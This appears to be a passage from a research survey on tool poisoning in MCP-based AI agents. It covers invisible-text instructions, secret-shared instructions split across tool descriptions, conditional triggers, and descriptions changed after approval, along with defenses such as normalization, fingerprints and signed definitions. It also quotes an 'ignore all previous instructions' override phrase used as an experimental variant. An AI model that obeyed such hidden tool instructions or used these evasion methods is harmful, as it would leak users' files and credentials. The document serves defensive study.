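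The study checked two defenses. The first was a keyword filter that flagged text containing both a commanding phrase and a sensitive term, such as a word for a password. It flagged none of 25 harmless descriptions but missed four of the eight attacks: the invisible instruction, two attacks phrased as settings in the input schema, and one that copied a trusted tool's name. The second defense was a person reading the approval screen. Only the invisible instruction was hidden there, so it was the only attack to get past both defenses.

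Both defenses were simple stand-ins for those in real products, so the counts don't measure how any particular client performs. Rashidi also didn't run a language model, so the study shows that invisible text arrives, but not whether a model could read it or would obey it.

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested whether models follow instructions written in invisible text. Each of 30 trivia questions contained a hidden instruction to give a different answer. Graves used two invisible encodings and varied the hints about them in the system prompt, from none to full decoding rules. In some runs, the model also had a tool for running code. The table shows how often the model gave only the hidden answer, averaged over the encodings and hints.

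| Model | Without the code tool | With the code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

Without hints or the code tool, no model followed the hidden instruction more than 1.1% of the time. With the tool but no hints, the rates were between 0% and 11%. With both, the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding reached 98% to 100%. The low rates therefore came mostly from models not noticing the text or not being able to decode it, and testing a model without hints or the tool would have overestimated its resistance. Models also differed in which encoding they handled better. With the code tool and some hints, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of instructions in one encoding and almost none in the other, while Claude Opus 4 did better with the second.

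The hints in this experiment were in the system prompt, where many attackers can't write. Someone who controls a tool description often can, and Graves lists descriptions as one place where an attacker might supply hints. But a human reviewer could notice a visible hint, and a trained model could distrust its plain English. If the model refused, the researchers would need to find out whether it was rejecting the hidden instruction or the request to decode it.

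A model that decodes an instruction and then refuses it hasn't necessarily shown source discipline. Graves also hid a version that began with an order to ignore all previous instructions. Claude Opus 4 followed the harmless wording 32.0% of the time and this attack wording 23.9%, while GPT-5.2's rate fell from 11.8% to 6.1%. These models seem to have decoded the text and then reacted to a familiar phrase in it. Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose from 43.7% to 59.6%, but the attack wording always came with full decoding rules, and the harmless wording often didn't. That difference could explain Sonnet's rise. It also makes the other two models' drops more striking, because they occurred despite the fuller rules. A test of source discipline should therefore use hidden instructions that contain no trigger words once decoded.

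Models' difficulty with decoding hidden text is not a lasting defense. In MCPTox, Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were often more susceptible to tool poisoning, which they attribute to better instruction following. Models that are better at decoding hidden text could likewise be more likely to follow the instructions in it.

### An instruction split across several tools

An attacker can also leave every tool description looking harmless. In *ShareLock*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) divide a malicious instruction into pieces and put each in a different tool's description. A later server update adds a trigger that leads the model to put the pieces together. Across four scenarios, several widely used models and two MCP clients, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on average. It was also better than existing single-tool poisoning attacks at evading detectors that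 examine descriptions.

The method uses threshold secret sharing, a technique from cryptography. Whoever splits a message chooses how many pieces are needed to recover it, and anyone with fewer learns nothing about the message. In a hypothetical attack, an instruction might be split into five pieces, each in a different tool's description, with any three enough to recover it. A reviewer who studied two of the descriptions couldn't work out the instruction, and deleting those two tools wouldn't stop the attack.

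A detector that reads one description at a time can't recover the instruction, however well it interprets language. It could only flag unexplained material in a description or catch the trigger. Reading all the descriptions together would help only if the detector also reconstructed the message.

If the agent's model reconstructs the instruction, it sees the complete text. A model that relies on familiar attack wording might recognize the attack then, but it wouldn't from the separate pieces. If all the tools come from one provider, combining the pieces doesn't break the scope rule. But an instruction to collect the user's private files would still be out of scope, even if it was split up.

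The high success rate shows that the tested models could usually reconstruct the instruction and rarely rejected it. It doesn't show what injection-resistant training would change. Testing that would require running the same four-way comparison on Liu and colleagues' attack, with the undivided instruction as the plain version.

### What character normalization can remove

Normalization converts variants of a character to one standard form, such as wide letters to ordinary ones. Standard normalization isn't enough to stop invisible text because it doesn't delete the invisible characters. Rashidi's keyword filter normalized every description before searching it and still missed the hidden instruction.

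A host can delete invisible characters before the tool description reaches the model. This is the strongest defense against invisible text because the model never receives the hidden instructions. Graves warns against deleting every zero-width character, because some Indian scripts and emoji need them, and recommends removing only those that attackers use to encode messages. Rashidi proposes that approval screens show a visible placeholder for any character they can't display, or withhold the description until the host has cleaned it.

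Neither measure affects instructions encoded in Base64, which uses only ordinary characters, or written in Spanish. *AttackEval* (2026), which ranked obfuscation as the most effective type of attack it tested, considers two further defenses. Decoding everything before inspection takes a lot of computing and introduces errors, and flagging all heavily encoded text produces many false alarms because models often handle encoded data for legitimate reasons. Flagging may work better for tool descriptions, which seldom need long encoded passages. But if a host treated foreign languages the same way, it would block honest providers who write in them.

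After a description is decoded or translated, the model also still has to judge whether it is true, which is the hardest step. If a Spanish description gives a false location for `path`, a perfect translation gives the same false location in English, and trained models already handle false English documentation poorly.

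## Conditional instructions and descriptions that change after approval

A tool with a conditional trigger, or one whose description changes after approval, can pass inspection and testing and still do harm later. The attacker doesn't need to disguise the instruction if nobody is checking when it takes effect. Training against prompt injection can help only if something in the model's context reveals the attack.

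### Conditions in the description and on the server

If the file reader redirects `path` only for files with "invoice" in their names, its description can include that condition. The model then reads the condition in every session, even if the user never asks for an invoice. Anyone who reviews the full description can read it too.

The condition can also be in the server's code, where neither the model nor a reviewer of the description can see it. The server might send a harmless description on most days and a poisoned one on others. It might also keep the description unchanged and misbehave only when it receives a particular call.

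*Trust No Tool* (2026) presents a benchmark of 1,753 tasks covering tools that misbehave in this last way. A malicious tool acts almost normally for most of a session and does harm only if the agent's final call matches a hidden rule. To match, the call must contain every value in one set, at least one value in another, and none of the safety settings the rule lists. For example, a payment tool could misdirect only transfers that go to a certain bank and lack a confirmation code. Its description would contain no instruction for the model to resist, so training against poisoned descriptions would give no protection.

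Under the July 2026 Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, a server must not change its set of tools between connections or in response to earlier requests on the same connection. The set may depend on the caller's credentials, so that users see only the tools they have permission to use. A dishonest server could abuse this exception to show a security reviewer's account a harmless list of tools, or it could break the rule.

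A condition in the description doesn't change how the scope rule applies. A quotation tool has no authority over the file reader's arguments, whether its instruction covers every file or only invoices. A model that relies on familiar attack wording would have more trouble with conditional instructions, because honest descriptions often include conditions, such as which format to use for large files, and the injections in Meta-SecAlign's training had none. A condition may also make an attack more effective, since Wang and colleagues suggested that injections moved into descriptions failed partly because they didn't specify when they applied.

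### How random tests miss a trigger

Suppose a condition arises in a share p of sessions, and the model then obeys the instruction with probability q. If sessions are independent, the chance that the model never obeys it in n random sessions is (1 − pq)^n. The table gives three examples.

| How often the condition arises | How often the model then obeys | Chance that 100 random sessions miss the attack | Sessions needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
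|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of sessions | Always | 37% | 299 |
| 1% of sessions | 12% of the time | 89% | About 2,500 |
| 0.01% of sessions | Always | 99% | About 30,000 |

An attacker can reach the bottom row by requiring two unrelated conditions that each occur in 1% of sessions. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists some possible conditions, including a fixed phrase, the content of a web page or email, and a particular set of tools or permissions. These can be combined in too many ways to test them all. Some occur only inside a particular agent system, so testing the same model in a chat window cannot trigger them.

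Researchers can avoid this problem by deliberately triggering the condition. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), which tests instructions planted in an agent's long-term memory, pairs each conditional rule with an ordinary task that activates it. For example, it pairs a rule to invite an extra account to calendar events with a benign request to create an event. Similarly, a test of the poisoned file reader should include a request for an invoice.

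The choice of condition can greatly change the result. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) tested instructions that were planted in an agent's session and triggered by a later request. The researchers wrote 50 cases for each type of trigger and kept the task, the planted instruction and the attacker's goal the same.

| Trigger | Qwen3.5-Plus | Qwen3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The tool call that the later request needs | 12% | 12% |
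| A cue about time | 88% | 82% |
| A combination of two harmless cues | 78% | 72% |

Testing only the first trigger would have suggested that these models usually resist dormant instructions. These attacks weren't in tool descriptions, so the rates may not carry over, but testing a single trigger could be misleading there too. A held-out test should therefore include more than one type of condition.

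Even a weak attack is easy to find once the tester controls the condition. If the model obeys 12% of the time, a tester who runs 50 sessions that all meet the condition has only about a 0.2% chance of missing the attack. But the tester has to know the condition. Researchers who write their own attacks always do. A reviewer can look for conditions in someone else's tool description, but a condition in the server's code could be anything.

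The test also needs sessions in which the condition is absent. A conditional attack should not affect those sessions, so if the undefended model opens the wrong file for every request, the test is measuring an ordinary attack. The trained model should still open the right file when the user asks for a project report, and it should follow legitimate conditional instructions. For example, if the description correctly specifies a different date format for invoices, the model should use that format only for invoices. Without these checks, a model that had learned to ignore every sentence containing "if" could get a perfect score.

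Dai and colleagues' results for GRAFT and Chen and colleagues' results for SecPO don't appear to separate conditional attacks from unconditional ones, so they don't show whether the protection extends to conditional triggers.

### Several meanings of "rug pull"

Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, define a rug pull broadly, as any malicious change to an approved tool's functions, data access or permission requirements. Guo and colleagues define it more narrowly in *MCPXKIT*, as an attacker remotely rewriting the tool's description after the user has installed it. Shen and colleagues list five forms: swapping the description, redirecting the server's address, adding malicious code, compromising software the server depends on, and making a series of small changes that each look harmless.

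These differences matter for training because only a change to the tool's definition gives the model new text to judge before it calls the tool. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool that later starts searching the user's documents for financial information. Its provider changes the code but still labels the tool version 1.0, and a model would see the same description before and after the change.

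Invariant Labs demonstrated the danger with a tool that supplied daily trivia. According to *MCPGuard* (2025), a modified version of the tool sent the user's WhatsApp chat history to the attacker's phone number while still appearing to offer harmless trivia.

### What the model can and can't notice

A host usually sends the model only the current description. If the new text contains a recognizable attack, the model can react as it would if the attack had been there from the start, so the test measures resistance to that style of attack, not the ability to notice a change. If an attacker replaced an honest description with one written by GRAFT, the best available prediction of the success rate against Dai and colleagues' trained model would be the 37.8% they measured without any replacement.

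The new text may also look ordinary. Suppose the file reader's approved description says that `path` begins at the project folder, and the current one says that it begins at a shared folder. An honest provider could have written either. A model that sees only the current description can't tell whether the provider has always used it or changed it yesterday. More training on descriptions can't solve this, because the current description doesn't show what the earlier one said.

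Some of that history may survive if the description changes during a session. The conversation might still contain earlier calls that used the project folder, and a model could detect that they don't match the new description. To learn to do this, it would need training examples that include the earlier calls as well as the new description.

### MCPSecBench

*MCPSECBENCH* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 types of attack on three platforms: Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI with GPT-4.1, and Cursor with its default settings. In its rug pull test, run 15 times on each platform, a server behaves harmlessly at first, then turns malicious and tries to steal data.

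The benchmark counts an attack as successful if it breaks one of several formal security rules. For rug pulls, the rule is that an agent should run only verified tools, and a changed tool no longer matches the verified version. A run counts as a refusal if the platform or model detects and rejects the malicious action. If an attack fails for an unrelated reason, such as a missing file, the run counts as an execution error. A language model judges the outcomes.

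The researchers also tried two defenses: MCIP, which checks tool calls, and Firewalled-Agentic-Networks (FAN), which relies mainly on fixed rules. The table gives the attack success rates for rug pulls.

| Platform | No added defense | With MCIP | With FAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | 93.3% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 73.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Cursor | 93.3% | 100% | 66.7% |

With 15 runs, the gap between 73.3% and 93.3% is only three successes, so it could easily be chance. The drop from 14 successes to none on Claude Desktop is too large to be chance. But with FAN, only nine of those 15 runs ended in a refusal, so the other six must have failed for other reasons.

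Yang and colleagues conclude that the platforms check a server at the beginning and then trust it blindly. That criticism is reasonable, but the test provides little evidence about whether a model can detect a change. In the one refusal the paper illustrates, the user asks a weather tool for the forecast for README.md, "no matter if it is a real city". Claude declines because README.md is a filename. It would have had the same reason to decline if the server had been malicious from the start.

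MCPSecBench therefore measures, at most, whether a model detects something odd in the malicious state. It doesn't test an ordinary-looking replacement description. A useful control would run the same malicious server without the harmless period. If the success rate stayed the same, the change itself would have had no effect on the model.

The rug pull in *MCPXKIT* is also a recognizable attack, because the attacker adds malicious instructions to the new description. Rashidi's test of a changed description didn't involve a model, so it doesn't measure either case.

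### Showing the model both versions

None of these tests gives the model both the approved and current descriptions and asks it to act on the difference. An experiment that did so would test whether models can use the approved description when they have it. It would compare undefended and trained models, each with and without that description, on malicious changes that look ordinary when read alone.

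The experiment would also need to include legitimate updates. A provider that had moved its files would make the same edit to the file reader's description as an attacker who wanted to redirect `path`. A model that saw both the old and new descriptions could tell that the folder had changed, but not why. It could still help by asking the user about edits that change where data comes from or goes, but not about trivial ones such as corrected spelling.

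### Fingerprints of approved descriptions

Ordinary software can detect a change without a model. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* does this with a tool fingerprint, a cryptographic hash of the tool's description and schema. A hash is a short code computed from data. Changing even one character produces a different code, and finding another text with the same code is practically impossible.

When the user approves a tool, the client stores a fingerprint of the tool's definition. Each time the client receives the definition again, it computes a new fingerprint and compares the two. If they differ, the client can withhold the tool until the user reviews the change. This works equally well for blatant commands, false documentation and invisible characters, because the comparison doesn't depend on what the text means.

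The fingerprint has to cover everything the model might read. Under the current specification, a tool's definition can include its name, title, description, icons, input and output schemas, and annotations about its behavior. In *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal project by jkelly-dev1 built on the July 2026 protocol, a fingerprint that covered only what the approval screen displayed caught one of eight changes. This shows how a fingerprint can miss the part that an attacker edits, but the developer chose the eight changes, so the result isn't an estimate of how often real attacks would get through.

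### Signed definitions and renewed approval

A fingerprint shows that a definition has changed but not who changed it. Bhatt and colleagues add digital signatures in ETDI, their proposed extension to MCP. The provider signs the whole definition, including its version number and the permissions the tool needs, with a private key. The client then makes these checks:

1. It uses the provider's public key to verify the signature, and rejects the tool if the signature is invalid.
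2. If the user has never approved the tool, it asks for approval.
3. If the version number is new, it asks for approval again.
4. If the version number is the same but the fingerprint differs from the stored one, it records possible tampering and asks for approval again.
5. If the version is older than the approved one, the client's own policy determines whether to allow it, warn the user or block it.
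6. Once the user approves, the client stores the new version number, fingerprint and permissions.

The signature stops an outsider from impersonating the provider or altering the definition on its way to the client, but a dishonest provider can still put a valid signature on a poisoned description. In a typical rug pull, the provider is the attacker, so the protection comes from the stored fingerprint and the renewed request for approval.

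ETDI can also include a fingerprint of the interface between the tool and its underlying service, so that a change to the interface triggers a new approval. But the code can change while the interface stays the same. The wallpaper tool could begin searching documents while accepting the same inputs and returning the same kind of output, and its fingerprint would still match.

*ProbeID* (2026) approaches that problem by sending a tool the same test inputs over time and comparing the results with those recorded when the client first admitted the tool. In one case, the results changed even though the recorded version and the test inputs had not. Harmless tools can also return different results. A tool for reading current conditions stayed at the maximum difference score throughout the study, and another tool's score rose to the maximum because of a change on the researchers' computer. A difference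 is therefore a reason to check the tool again, but not proof of an attack. Test inputs would also miss a hidden condition that none of them met, as random sessions do.

Renewed approval works only if users read what they approve. Huang and colleagues warn of approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests begin to accept them without looking. In two of the clients they studied, Claude Desktop and Cline, users had to scroll sideways to read the full values in a tool call. Frequent updates could make the problem worse. In one MCP registry, *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) found 37,160 version changes among 8,900 servers with more than one published version, an average of about four each. Not every new version changes a tool's definition. When one does, users can't look up what changed, because the registry doesn't keep a history of definitions. To show users the difference, the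 client has to save the approved text, not just its fingerprint.

### What the July 2026 specification requires

The tools page of the July 2026 specification doesn't require clients to fingerprint definitions, check signatures or ask for approval again when a definition changes. It recommends that applications show users which tools the model can use and ask for confirmation before operations. It also requires clients to treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but has no equivalent rule for the tool's description.

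The list of changes since the November 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) has nine major and twelve minor entries, none of which adds such a check. Neither the new cache lifetimes nor the change notices require the client to compare new definitions with those the user approved. The release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes stricter authorization rules, which help clients send credentials to the right place, but an authorized server can still rewrite its tool descriptions.

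A proposal called SEP-1766 would require servers to publish a fingerprint for every tool. According to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), it was still open on 1 May 2026, and it isn't among the changes in the July release. Published fingerprints would make comparisons easier, but a malicious server could publish a correct fingerprint for its new, poisoned description, so the client would still need to keep the old one. An internet draft by Sharif combines signed tool definitions with this kind of stored record.

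For now, protection depends on the developers of individual clients and servers. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the July revision as a whole moves responsibility for security toward them. In March 2026, Shen and colleagues reported that clients did not alert users when a tool's definition changed. Products such as Microsoft's gateway can add a check for such changes, but the specification's rules for tools don't require one.

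### Descriptions poisoned before approval

A fingerprint can't show whether the original description was poisoned. If the user approves a poisoned description, the client stores the fingerprint of that text, and every later check matches. An attacker who includes the condition about invoices in the file reader's first description never has to change it. The tool can work normally for months and then redirect `path` when the user asks for an invoice, while its fingerprint stays the same and its signature stays valid.

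Clients can screen descriptions before asking for the first approval, but the screening program then has to detect a false statement without an earlier version to compare it with. GRAFT's descriptions usually got past such programs.
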